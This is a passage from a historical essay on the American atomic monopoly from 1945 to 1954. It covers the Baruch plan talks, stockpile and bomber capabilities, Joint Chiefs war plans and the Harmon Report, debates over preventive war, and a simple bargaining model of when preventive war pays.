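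Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later by proposing a treaty to ban the bomb. Every country would destroy its atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect, which in practice applied only to the United States because no other country had any. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. One United Nations committee would organise the exchange of atomic information and another would monitor compliance.

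The Soviet position on inspection shifted somewhat that autumn. On 12 October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, warned that Moscow appeared to oppose all verification. David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, describes newly available cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. On 7 November Molotov proposed permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved two days later. However, these bodies would have worked within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. At the end of December the commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still had no practical chance of adoption, because it faced a Soviet veto in the Security Council.

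### The sequencing problem

Both governments said they wanted a world without national atomic weapons, but each proposed that the other take the first serious risk. The table shows a simplified version of the American sequence.

| Stage | What the United States gives up | What the Soviet Union gives up | If the scheme collapses here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of resources | Very little | The location of its uranium and the progress of its programme | The United States keeps its bombs and knows more about where to aim them. |
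| The Authority takes over mines and plants | Know-how and, gradually, its own plants | Its independent programme, and the closure of its territory to foreigners | The Soviet Union has learned how to build a bomb faster but has lost time. The United States still has its stockpile. |
| Disposal of the bombs | Its stockpile | Any hope of a bomb of its own | The United States faces a larger Soviet army in Europe without its main counterweight, and a hidden Soviet programme could win the race. |

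The side that makes the last concession can wait for the other side to make its concessions and then decide whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since the United States could have walked away after the survey and lost little. Wallace made the same complaint to Truman in July 1946, writing that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking it to show both first.

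The sequence of steps in Gromyko's proposal was just as one-sided. The United States would have destroyed its stockpile within three months, while a Soviet programme could have continued in secret. American officials saw the bomb as compensation for conventional forces that were shrinking fast.

Smaller steps might have narrowed the gap but would not have closed it. An inspection thorough enough to assure Washington that there was no secret Soviet bomb programme would also have shown it where the Soviet plants were, and the Soviet Union, without a bomb of its own, had good reason to fear an attack on them. A less intrusive inspection would have left the United States unsure whether a secret programme existed. The Soviet government also worried that foreigners moving freely around the country might weaken its hold on power.

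### Why the negotiations failed

One explanation is that Stalin wanted a bomb whatever the Americans offered. Holloway points out that Stalin launched a crash programme in August 1945, and reads Soviet diplomacy in 1946 as an effort to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. This is strong evidence about Stalin after Hiroshima, but weaker evidence about how he would have responded to Bohr's approach in 1944, when the Soviet project was small and the two countries were allies. Gromyko also said Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either, so his recollection supports the case against the Americans too.

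The case that the United States made its offer in bad faith rests on the plan's terms. Baruch and his team thought the plan was the most the United States could safely offer, and they preferred no agreement to a worse one because they expected to stay ahead for decades. At least one historian whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite considers the plan a deliberate propaganda ploy. But protecting the monopoly and protecting against cheating required much the same terms. An American government that sincerely wanted international control would still have been reluctant to disarm before inspectors were at work, so putting inspection first does not by itself show bad faith. Baruch's insistence on removing the veto is harder to defend, because it gained so little.

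The third explanation is that the Americans planned late and argued among themselves. More than twenty months passed between the Bush-Conant memorandum and Baruch's speech, and most of the detailed work happened in seven weeks of early 1946. Bush told Stimson in November 1945 that he had never taken part in anything "so completely unorganized". Secrecy made things worse because few policymakers knew basic facts. According to the Truman Library, Truman said at one cabinet meeting that he did not know how many bombs the country had. Meanwhile, relations with the Soviet Union were deteriorating over Iran, Turkey and eastern Europe, and a spy scandal in early 1946 hardened public opinion.

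Better planning would probably have produced a better offer, but it is much less likely to have produced an agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that several causes were each enough to prevent one. They think only very different circumstances could have changed the outcome, such as a Soviet Union content with junior status, or Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945. Their judgment seems right for 1946 but is less certain for 1944, when nobody made the Soviets an offer.

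### How serious the offer was

The plan's designers were sincere. They told their own government that it would lose its lead, and they proposed a body with far more power over member states than the United Nations had. The State Department sponsored their work, and Truman made a version of it official policy even though polls showed that the public opposed sharing anything, as did much of Congress. If Stalin had accepted Baruch's terms in full, the United States would have found it very embarrassing to withdraw.

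However, Truman had lost interest in international control by the middle of 1946, once he decided that concessions would not restrain Soviet foreign policy. From then on, his administration negotiated mainly so that the Soviet Union would be blamed for the failure of the talks. It had also passed over the least risky way of showing that it was serious, which was to pause bomb production. Stimson had suggested a mutual halt, and Bush and Groves had suggested keeping the fissile material in bars. Stalin would probably have carried on regardless, but the United States was adding so few bombs in 1946 that it would have risked little by pausing for some months, and it could have started again whenever it liked. Instead, it kept making bombs while it negotiated, and seventeen days after Baruch's speech it exploded one over a fleet of target ships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

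## American bombs and war plans, 1945 to 1949

For at least the first three years of its monopoly, the United States could not have carried out the atomic attack that its planners thought a war with the Soviet Union would require. In September 1945, about five weeks after Hiroshima, the Army Air Forces asked General Groves for at least 123 bombs and preferably 466. The country then had material for one or two. Groves thought the request excessive. The stockpile did not reach 123 bombs until about the beginning of 1949.

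### How many bombs there were

NRDC's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads*, compiled by an American environmental group, gives a higher total for each of these years than the U.S. Department of Energy does.

| Year | Department of Energy | NRDC | Midpoint between the department's figure for this year and the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 31.5 |
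| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 234.5 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | 368.5 |

The NRDC figures are almost certainly derived from the official ones, as the last column shows. NRDC labels its figures as year-end counts, so its compilers seem to have treated the department's numbers as mid-year counts and estimated the values in between. The department's numbers probably are mid-year counts, at least for the later years. By June 1948 the United States had parts for about fifty bombs of the Nagasaki type, which matches the official figure for 1948. If so, all 170 bombs listed for 1949 existed before the Soviet test in August.

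Counts also differ because bombs in these years were stored as parts, so a count of nuclear cores could differ from a count of casings or complete sets. In April 1947 the stockpile probably held enough parts for seven bombs, none of them fully assembled. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) reports that there were fewer than a dozen cores in 1946, and that technical trouble threatened to close at least part of the plant that made plutonium for them. One witness recalled that Truman "looked grim and gray" when he learned the true state of the stockpile in 1947. At the time, military planners thought they needed about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union.

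Better designs help explain the growth from 1948. Tests that spring produced explosions of 37 and 41 kilotons, about twice the force of the Nagasaki bomb, and the new designs used scarce material more efficiently. According to Norris, Cochran and Arkin, manufacture of the first mass-produced bomb began in March 1949. If the official counts are for mid-year, that bomb can explain only the last part of the increase from 50 to 170.

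### Assembling and delivering them

A well-trained team needed about two days to assemble a bomb. The wartime teams had gone back to civilian life, and the Army didn't form its first replacement team until August 1947. It formed a second that December and a third in March 1948. If each team could work on one bomb at a time, the three would have taken about five weeks to assemble the fifty bombs available that summer. By the end of 1949 the three services had 19 teams.

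Aircraft to deliver the bombs were almost as scarce. The Army Air Forces shrank from 243 groups in March 1945 to a low of 48, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Early Atomic Air*. The new Strategic Air Command was to deliver the bombs, but in May 1946 its only unit able to do so was the 509th Composite Group in New Mexico, which had bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, according to the magazine's *Strategic Air Command*.

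Only modified B-29 bombers could carry the Nagasaki-type weapon. Jacob Battle puts the number available in 1947 at 22. At the start of 1948 the 509th had 32 in working order and only six crews qualified to fly atomic missions. It had enough trained men to form another fourteen in an emergency.

The B-29 could not fly from bases in the United States to the Soviet Union and back. Every plan therefore depended on foreign airfields, and transport aircraft had to fly the bomb parts and assembly teams there before any attack could begin. Even from those airfields, up to a fifth of the target cities were too far away for a round trip, so attacking them would have meant losing the aircraft and crew.

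In May 1947 Strategic Air Command ordered 101 B-29s to make a mock attack on New York, but mechanical faults kept 30 of them on the ground. In January 1949 its new commander, General Curtis LeMay, sent his crews on simulated attacks against an air base near Dayton, Ohio, at night and at combat altitude. They made 303 attacks, with an average error of 10,000 feet, or about three kilometres. Two-thirds of the bombs would have landed more than 7,000 feet from the target, too far to do it much harm.

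### From Pincher to Offtackle

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had no agreed war plan until May 1948. Their planners moved from regional studies to detailed schedules for an air offensive, according to the official history *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy* (Condit, 1996). In all the plans, the war began with a Soviet attack that overran most of Western Europe.

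| Plan | Expected Soviet advance | American atomic attack | What was to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincher studies, from March 1946 | Across the Rhine to the Pyrenees, and into the Middle East | No bombs or cities specified | Possibly an invasion through the Black Sea |
| Broiler, March 1948 | Most of Europe within 45 days | About 20 urban areas | Ground operations in the Middle East after ten months |
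| Halfmoon, May 1948 | Western Europe and the Middle Eastern oilfields | Air offensive by day 15, with no detailed atomic annex | Reopening the Mediterranean and retaking the oil after a year |
| Trojan, January 1949 | Much the same | 133 bombs on 70 cities | More atomic and conventional bombing |
| Offtackle, December 1949 | Much the same | 292 bombs in three months | A return to Western Europe after about two years |

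The number of bombs in each plan had little to do with how many existed when the planners began. In July 1947, planners drafted an attack with 34 bombs on 24 cities, assuming that between 100 and 200 would be available. The United States had about 13. Most planners did not know this because the size of the stockpile was secret even from them.

By the time of Trojan, the number of bombs available was much closer to the number the plan required. The Joint Chiefs concluded that existing bombs plus two months of wartime production would cover the 133 they wanted. The official counts of 50 bombs in mid-1948 and 170 in mid-1949 support that conclusion. They imply growth of about ten bombs a month, which would put the stockpile at nearly 120 when the Chiefs approved the plan. The plan called for a first strike of 20 to 25 bombs by the ninth day of the war, and eventually for eight bombs on Moscow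 and seven on Leningrad.

Offtackle, which the Joint Chiefs approved three months after the Soviet test, raised the number of targets to 123. The Air Force had enough target information to attack only 60 of them and would have had to send reconnaissance flights over the rest during the war. Strategic Air Command could have flown only about 2,000 of the 6,000 sorties the plan called for in the first two months.

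None of the plans dealt much with how the war would end. Broiler was written without political instructions, so it set its own war aims, which were to push the Soviet Union back to its 1939 borders and make it abandon aggression. According to Condit, it stated that nobody could yet predict the final operations against the Soviet Union. In November 1948 the policy paper NSC 20/4 provided some guidance. It ruled out starting a war and told the military not to plan for unconditional surrender or an occupation. This gave the planners little help, because Offtackle covered only the opening stages. It assumed that 41 American divisions would eventually land in Europe, much as Allied armies had done in 1944, but did not specify what the bombing would have achieved by then.

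The Joint Chiefs had doubts about the strategy. Admiral Louis Denfeld, the head of the Navy, objected in April 1948 that it handed Western Europe's people and industry to the Soviet Union without a fight. He wanted to defend the Rhine, but the Western powers had far too few troops for that, and Truman would not pay for more. The Joint Chiefs wanted about $29 billion for fiscal year 1950 and got about half. Condit attributes the reliance on atomic bombing largely to these spending limits.

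### Was Plan Totality a bluff?

Some popular accounts describe an earlier plan called Totality, which General Dwight Eisenhower supposedly drew up in August 1945 on Truman's orders. It named 20 Soviet cities to attack with 20 to 30 bombs. The same accounts call it disinformation meant to mislead Moscow about American strength.

The argument is right that the United States could not have carried out Totality in 1945. In August it had enough plutonium for one more bomb and expected to build about six more by October. But this does not show that the plan was a deception, since the Air Force was serious when it requested 466 bombs, which were just as far out of reach. A secret plan also could not deceive the Soviet Union unless the Soviets saw it, and the accounts give no evidence that anyone passed it to them. Condit dates joint planning for a Soviet war from March 1946 and does not discuss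 Totality, although that is only weak evidence because his volume begins in 1947. Until someone produces an order to leak the plan, it is safer to regard Totality as a list of targets that the United States had no means of attacking.

### The Harmon Report

In October 1948 James Forrestal, by then Secretary of Defense, asked the Joint Chiefs whether the Air Force could deliver the bombs called for in their main plan, and what the bombs would do to the Soviet war effort if delivered. The chiefs gave the first question to the Air Force and the second to a committee of six officers, two from each service, under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the Air Force.

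*Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, the committee's report of 12 May 1949 by Harmon, Rice and colleagues, examined the first phase of Trojan, the atomic attack on 70 cities over about 30 days. The committee was instructed to assume that every bomb would reach its target area. It also assumed that half would land within 3,000 feet of the aiming point.

On these generous assumptions they estimated that:

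- Soviet industrial capacity would fall by 30 to 40 per cent, though not permanently;
- as many as 2.7 million people would die and another 4 million would be injured, out of 28 million in the target cities;
- oil refining would suffer severe damage, and aviation fuel would soon run short.

The committee concluded that the attack would not by itself "bring about capitulation" or critically weaken the Soviet leadership's hold on the country. It would confirm to most Soviet citizens what their government said about foreign enemies and make them more willing to fight. Soviet armies could still advance quickly into Western Europe and the Middle East, slowing only later as fuel and equipment ran out.

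Even so, the committee recommended using atomic bombs early, because they were the only means of doing serious damage quickly and it expected them to reduce Allied casualties in the rest of the war. The committee thought bombing would help win the war, but that a long war would still be necessary.

The estimates of industrial damage deserve more trust than the psychological ones. The committee could compare maps of factories with the known effects of the bomb, but its views on Soviet morale came from reading and interviews. The Joint Chiefs made the same distinction when they forwarded the report in July and called the psychological findings informed opinion. They accepted the damage estimate of 30 to 40 per cent for industry as a whole, but added that the speed of the destruction would also delay recovery.

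Forrestal's other question caused a much angrier argument. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief, told Forrestal he was absolutely certain his crews could put the bomb where it was wanted. Denfeld replied that Vandenberg was relying on assumptions about Soviet defences that nobody could confirm. Denfeld had an interest in saying so, because the Navy was competing with the Air Force for money and wanted a large aircraft carrier that could launch atomic bombers. But in March 1949 the Joint Chiefs' intelligence committee largely agreed with him. It found that the Air Force had simplified the evidence, and that so little was known about Soviet air defences that they might well be stronger than anyone thought. It also rejected an Air Force forecast that the attack would cut Soviet industrial output by half.

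### From stockpile to targets hit

A rough calculation shows how much the answer to that question mattered. It assumes that the Air Force would have sent all 170 bombs in the official count for 1949 against Trojan's 70 cities, though the plan required only 133.

1. *Losses.* A later American estimate put bomber losses at 35 per cent for night attacks and 50 per cent by day. Suppose the crews flew at night and all the losses came before they dropped their bombs. About 110 bombs would have reached the target areas.

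2. *Misses.* Count a bomb as a hit if it landed within 7,000 feet of its aiming point. At Dayton only a third did, which would give about 37 hits.

3. *Comparison.* Those 37 hits could have damaged at most 37 of the 70 cities. The Harmon committee had assumed that all 133 bombs would arrive.

If the bombers had instead achieved the accuracy that the committee assumed, with the usual bell-shaped spread of errors, about 98 per cent of the 110 bombs that arrived, or about 108, would have landed within 7,000 feet. The true figure for mid-1949 was probably between this and the estimate based on Dayton, which was a first attempt under difficult conditions and in bad weather. Some bombers would also have been lost on the way home.

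The same method gives much smaller numbers for earlier years. In 1947 the 13 bombs in the stockpile would have produced about three hits at Dayton's accuracy, while a draft target list had 24 cities. At the start of 1948, the shortage of crews may have been an even tighter limit. If each mission lost 35 per cent of its crews before they reached the target, the six qualified crews would have delivered about 11 bombs in total before all of them were lost.

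Three atomic explosions over Soviet cities would still have been a catastrophe, and Soviet leaders could not have been sure that there would be only three. The monopoly may have frightened them more than the actual numbers justified. But American officials who knew the figures had little reason to expect a quick victory, and those who didn't could easily overestimate what the bomb would do.

### Who controlled the weapons

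Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the civilian Atomic Energy Commission held the weapons, while the Air Force had the aircraft and the war plans. Secrecy kept most of Congress from knowing how many weapons there were, even as it voted on the size of the Air Force. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) describes a 1949 speech in which Senator Brien McMahon, the Act's principal author, asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred, and complained that only the commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew.

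Officers argued that they could not prepare properly for war with weapons they were not allowed to hold. Their case became more urgent in the summer of 1948, when the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin. Transferring bombs to the military during a crisis would take time, and the plans already needed days or weeks to move everything to foreign bases. Supporters of civilian custody argued that it kept the decision to use the bomb with the President by ensuring that no commander could act before he did.

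Truman settled the dispute at a meeting in July 1948 by refusing to hand over the bombs. Wellerstein's *What You May Not Know About Truman*, which summarises the argument of his book *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), quotes the President telling the military leaders, "You have got to understand that this isn't a military weapon." Truman said it killed women, children and unarmed people, and that the government had to treat it differently from rifles and cannon.

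Truman had already objected to Halfmoon when he heard about it in May. He asked for a second plan that did not use atomic bombs, because an international agreement might outlaw them or the American public might not allow their use. Forrestal told the Joint Chiefs in July to disregard the request. Kenneth Royall, the Secretary of the Army, meanwhile asked the National Security Council to decide what the policy was.

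The council answered with NSC-30, which it adopted on 16 September 1948. The paper required the armed forces to be ready to use atomic weapons promptly and to plan accordingly, but the President alone would decide whether to use them, when he thought such a decision was necessary. It did not list the circumstances in which he would approve their use. The planners could therefore continue their work, while Truman remained free to refuse.

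Wellerstein sees the refusal in July as part of a consistent effort by Truman, who was horrified by Hiroshima and Nagasaki, to keep the bomb out of military hands and out of use. The record of the meeting supports this view of his feelings. But Truman also held down spending on conventional forces, which left the Joint Chiefs with no quick way to strike back at the Soviet Union except the bomb. If Soviet armies had invaded Western Europe in 1949, Truman could have withheld the bomb, but his commanders had no other plan ready.

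## Threats and preventive war against the Soviet Union, 1945 to 1954

Preventive war had American advocates throughout the atomic monopoly, but no President adopted it. The two officials who called for it most openly, a Navy Secretary and an Air Force general, did so in the summer of 1950, a year after the first Soviet test. The government also rarely used the bomb as a threat, and it won no clear concessions when it did.

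### Groves, Russell and von Neumann

On 2 January 1946 General Groves wrote a memorandum on what atomic weapons meant for the Army. He argued that a truly realistic United States would not let any country make atomic weapons unless it was a firm and trusted ally. If any other country started to make them, he argued, such a United States would destroy its capacity to do so before it became a threat. The State Department published the memorandum in *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy*, a collection of documents from 1946.

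Groves still ran the bomb programme, but he commanded no bombers and did not make foreign policy. He was describing what a more ruthless country would do, and he complained that his own was too idealistic to do it. He usually estimated that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, so he had little reason to press for a decision. To carry out such a strike, the Air Force would also have needed to know where the Soviet plants were, and American intelligence had very little information on their locations.

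After the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch plan, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who held no office, urged the countries that supported international control to form an alliance and threaten Moscow with war unless it accepted inspection. He hoped the threat would be enough. In a private letter of May 1948, he conceded that Soviet armies would first overrun Western Europe and do damage that no reconquest could repair, but he still thought the war would be worth fighting. In the 1950s he denied having held such views, then acknowledged them on BBC television in 1959.

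Ray Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (1994), argues that Russell wanted a conditional threat and never called for an attack regardless of the Soviet answer. That distinction is fair, but such a threat works only if the country making it is prepared to go to war, and the 1948 letter suggests that Russell was. Winston Churchill, then Britain's opposition leader, took a milder position that October. He wanted the West to present its demands while it alone had the bomb, because he thought it could then get a settlement without bloodshed.

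John von Neumann, a mathematician who had helped design the Nagasaki bomb, wanted to attack the Soviet Union. He was sure that Soviet spies had obtained much of the design and thought that war would become inevitable once the Soviet Union had an arsenal. His best-known remark on the subject is: "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" Clay Blair quoted it in *Life* in February 1957, just after von Neumann's death. Blair did not record it in an official setting, so although it is good evidence of von Neumann's opinion, it is poor evidence of what he advised the government. Dialogue Review, a management magazine, points out that von Neumann was on the political right and Russell was a socialist, so the idea had support on both sides.

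### The case for the first blow inside the armed services

Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, describes similar arguments by officers, most of whom made them in classified papers or professional journals. A 1947 report on the air war against Japan, written mainly by General Orvil Anderson, argued that an enemy commits an act of war when it builds a force meant for America's eventual destruction, so destroying that force first is defence. This definition removes the difference between preventive war and self-defence, since a general who suspects a rival's intentions can apply it to almost any army.

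Admiral Ralph Ofstie went further in an April 1948 memorandum to the Navy's General Board, strongly advocating a preventive war fought largely with atomic weapons. He also hinted at a surprise biological attack if there was evidence that the Soviet Union intended one.

The final report on the Bikini tests contained the proposal that came closest to official policy. An evaluation board under Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, submitted the report in December 1947, with Ofstie among its special advisers. The board concluded that offensive measures would be the only generally effective defence against atomic attack. It said the United States therefore had to be ready to use them before an enemy could do significant damage, and needed to revise what it counted as aggression.

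The Joint Chiefs put brackets around these paragraphs when they sent the report to Truman, and told him that the proposed change was a political decision for him to make. They did not argue against it. In his own covering letter, Forrestal explained that the paragraphs concerned a law redefining aggression, which would make it the President's duty, after consulting the Cabinet, to order atomic retaliation to prevent an atomic attack. The attack would not yet have happened, and Gentile takes the word "retaliation" as a cover for surprise attack. Truman, who later wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace," did not take up the proposal.

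Some of this evidence concerns pre-emption more than preventive war, and the Bikini report could be read either way. All the main war plans of the period began with a Soviet attack. Gentile is more convincing about how close these plans were to plans for preventive war. An air offensive against industry works best for the side that starts it, so officers who believed in such an offensive needed a reason to wait.

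### Matthews and Anderson in 1950

On 25 August 1950, two months into the Korean War, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews gave a speech at the Boston Navy Yard. He said the United States should declare world peace its objective and be willing to pay any price for it, "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". The State Department promptly disowned the speech. Truman kept Matthews in office until the following summer and then made him ambassador to Ireland.

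Anderson, by then commandant of the Air War College, had taught officers for three years that the only defence against bombers was to destroy the enemy's capacity to produce them. Days after Matthews spoke, Anderson told a newspaper interviewer that he could break up the Soviet Union's five atomic sites within a week if ordered to. General Vandenberg, the Air Force chief, relieved him of his post, and Anderson retired at the end of the year.

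Anderson had publicly contradicted the official policy of containment, and Gentile adds that he had frightened people. His superiors had tolerated much the same argument in his lectures. The strategist Bernard Brodie wrote to him on 2 September that the affair had put his view to the nation more forcefully than would otherwise have been possible. Few Americans shared this view. In a Gallup poll that July, 14 per cent favoured declaring war on the Soviet Union at once. Brodie later described preventive war before 1950 as a live issue among "a very small but earnest minority".

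### How two administrations rejected it

By then the Truman administration had considered the question in writing. *NSC 68*, a review of national security policy that Paul Nitze's group of State and Defense officials completed in April 1950, warned that the Soviet Union would be able to deliver a heavy surprise atomic attack within four or five years. The case for preventive war looks strongest in that situation, because the stronger side can see its advantage ending.

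The group considered four courses of action: continuing existing policies, withdrawing into isolation, going to war, and quickly building up the strength of the non-communist countries. It rejected war partly on military grounds, judging that bombing would probably not make the Kremlin surrender and that Soviet forces could still take most or all of Eurasia. It also objected on moral and political grounds. Many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, the shock of having started the war would be "morally corrosive", and allies would doubt the war's justice, which would make a decent peace harder to build afterwards. The group made an exception only for a counter-attack against a Soviet attack that was already on its way or imminent.

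Nitze's group wanted a large military build-up, and listing war and isolation as alternatives made a build-up look moderate, so rejecting war suited the group's purpose. But its military reasons for rejecting war repeated what the Harmon committee had found a year earlier, and the RAND study *Striking First* judges that aversion to striking first was particularly prominent in the deliberations behind NSC 68.

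Both Presidents still thought about preventive war after it was rejected. On 27 January 1952, with the Korean War at a stalemate, Truman drafted an ultimatum in his private journal giving Moscow ten days. If the Soviet Union refused, he would destroy its cities and China's. "This means all-out war", he wrote. He never sent the ultimatum, and it reads more like anger than planning, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that he could not contemplate using the bomb again.

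Eisenhower considered preventive war more calmly and for longer. In September 1953, a month after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device, he wrote to his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, about the cost of an endless arms race. He suggested that the government might then have to ask whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war "at the most propitious moment". The administration's basic policy paper of October 1953, NSC 162/2, instead relied on the ability to retaliate massively. In May 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs proposed that Eisenhower consider "deliberately precipitating war" before Soviet thermonuclear weapons became a real menace. That year he asked the National Security Council whether the United States should get ready to fight, and added that he had never raised the question facetiously.

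Eisenhower settled the question of preventive war in late 1954 by approving a policy paper under which the United States and its allies "must reject the concept of preventive war" and acts intended to provoke war. The American monopoly on atomic weapons had ended five years earlier, under Truman.

### Whether the monopoly won concessions

Political scientists distinguish two ways of using a weapon without firing it. Deterrence aims to stop a rival from doing something, while compellence aims to make the rival give something up or change course. Byrnes tried compellence at the London conference of September 1945, where he wanted changes to the governments of Romania and Bulgaria. He made no threat and relied on the bomb's existence. Molotov teased him about having an atomic bomb in his pocket and conceded nothing of importance. The conference broke up on 2 October without agreement.

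David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), concludes that the American monopoly probably made the Soviet Union more careful about using force but less willing to compromise, because Stalin feared that any concession would look like weakness. If so, hinting at the bomb hurt the American position in negotiations over territory that Soviet troops already held. Truman later claimed that he had forced Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946 with an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one.

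In July 1948, three weeks after the Soviet Union began its blockade of Berlin, the United States sent about sixty B-29s to Britain. Newspapers described them as atomic bombers, but none had the modifications needed to carry an atomic bomb, and no bombs went with them. The Soviet Union lifted the blockade on 12 May 1949, ten months after the aircraft arrived. By then the airlift had shown that the Western powers could supply the city through a winter, and their counter-blockade was hurting the Soviet zone. These two developments explain the timing much better than the bombers do. Soviet forces never seriously attacked the transport aircraft, and the B-29s may have helped deter them, but Stalin had other reasons to avoid a war.

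Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann's *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) examined more than 200 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state threatened force to make another change its behaviour. It found that threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states. It argues that a threat works best when the state making it could seize what it wants, or could carry out the punishment without doing itself much harm. Atomic bombs are poorly suited to either purpose. The United States could not have occupied Romania with them, and using them there would have appalled its own allies.

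Other researchers have found the opposite. In *Winning with the Bomb* (2009), Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal reported that nuclear states tend to prevail in crises against opponents without nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), Matthew Kroenig found that the state with more nuclear weapons usually does better, but he studied crises in which both sides had them, so his result is less relevant to a monopoly.

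The two sets of findings partly measure different things. Beardsley and Asal count it as a success when a state preserves the status quo in a crisis, but that outcome would not appear among Sechser and Fuhrmann's successful demands. Sechser and Fuhrmann also count only threats that a state made, so they miss concessions that a weaker rival offers before anyone demands them. From 1945 to 1949, the United States made almost no explicit atomic threats against the Soviet Union, so nobody can know how Stalin would have answered one. But possessing the bomb, and letting others think about it, was not enough to move Soviet troops out of eastern Europe.

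### When preventive war pays

A simple model helps explain why a state with a monopoly might start a war, and what could hold it back. It adapts an argument from James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Two states, A and B, dispute something that yields a benefit every year. One unit is one year's full benefit, and all costs are measured in the same units.

- A would win a war this year with probability p1, and a war in any later year with probability p2, which is lower because B is catching up.
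- The winner of a war keeps the whole benefit for ever. Fighting costs A a one-off amount cA and costs B a one-off amount cB.
- Both states value next year's benefit at a fraction d of this year's, so a permanent benefit of one unit a year is worth 1/(1 − d) today.

The derivation has four steps.

1. *War now.* A can expect p1/(1 − d) − cA.

2. *Peace from next year.* B will accept any division that leaves it at least as well off as war would. A can therefore claim a yearly share of up to p2 + (1 − d)cB. Over all later years that share is worth p2/(1 − d) + cB, as valued next year.

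3. *The best possible peace.* This year B can offer A, at most, the whole benefit of one unit. Adding the later years, discounted once, gives A a total of 1 + d × [p2/(1 − d) + cB].

4. *Comparison.* War pays if the first amount is larger than the third. Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) and rearranging gives:

   p1 − d × p2 > (1 − d)(1 + cA + d × cB)

The left side is what A loses by waiting, and the right side is what A gives up by fighting. B would promise to continue making generous concessions after it catches up, but it would then have no reason to keep the promise. War can therefore be A's best choice even though both sides would be better off avoiding it. International control was partly an attempt to make such a promise enforceable.

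The table uses d = 0.9, which makes a permanent benefit of one unit a year worth ten units, and p2 = 0.5, which means A expects to become B's equal.

| Chance of winning now (p1) | Cost to each side | Loss from waiting (left side) | Price of fighting (right side) | Value of war now | Value of the best peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 6.0 | 8.2 |
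| 0.6 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 5.0 | 6.4 |

A gains from war only in the first row. If each side would lose one year's benefit by fighting, A needs a chance of winning above 0.74. If A's chance of winning is 0.9, each side's loss has to stay below about 1.8 years' benefit.

In the model, greater harm to B makes war less attractive to A, because B will concede more to avoid it. This assumes that A can turn B's fear into concessions, and the American record from 1945 to 1949 gives little support for that. The model also treats each government as one person calculating from known odds. Nobody in Washington knew the odds, so the numbers are useful for showing how one consideration affects another, but they cannot settle what Truman should have done.

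### Explanations of American restraint

One explanation is that the United States had **too few bombs**, which lowers p1, as in the third row. This fits the years up to 1948 very well, but less well from 1950, when the stockpile was much larger and growing quickly.

**Western Europe was exposed.** The Soviet army could have answered an atomic attack by advancing to the Atlantic, which raises cA, A's losses from war. If A loses three units in a war and B only one, the right side becomes 0.49, so A is worse off going to war even with a 90 per cent chance of winning. This danger remained after the stockpile had grown, and both the Harmon committee and Nitze's group gave it great weight.

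**There was no plan for occupying Russia.** In the model, victory lasts for ever, which would have required somebody to govern the Soviet Union or at least stop it from rebuilding. If the result of a war held for only five years, after which the two sides bargained again as equals, war would be worth about 6.2 to A and peace 6.4, using the favourable figures in the first row. This problem troubled Eisenhower. In June 1954 he asked a group of senior officers what the civilised world would do with a starving territory that stretched from the Elbe to Vladivostok and had no government.

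**Leaders refused on moral and political grounds.** Revulsion at preventive war can be modelled as a higher cost of war (cA), which a large enough advantage would outweigh. It can also keep a President from making the calculation at all. Dialogue Review lists the human, moral, political and financial costs of bombing twenty Soviet cities among the restraints on American action. It also describes a hypothetical state that could disarm every other country without killing anyone. In the model, that state has costs of zero and needs only a 55 per cent chance of success for war to be worthwhile.

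A fifth explanation is that many American leaders did not expect their advantage to end soon. Groves, for example, thought it would last twenty years. If A expects to have the same 90 per cent chance of winning in later years, the left side falls to 0.09, and war would not be worthwhile even if it did A no harm. Freedman and Michaels (2019) similarly argue in *Strategy for an Atomic Monopoly* that leaders could put off hard choices about strategy as long as the monopoly lasted. The expectation of a long lead would also explain why calls for war grew louder in 1950, after the Soviet test had shown how little time was left.

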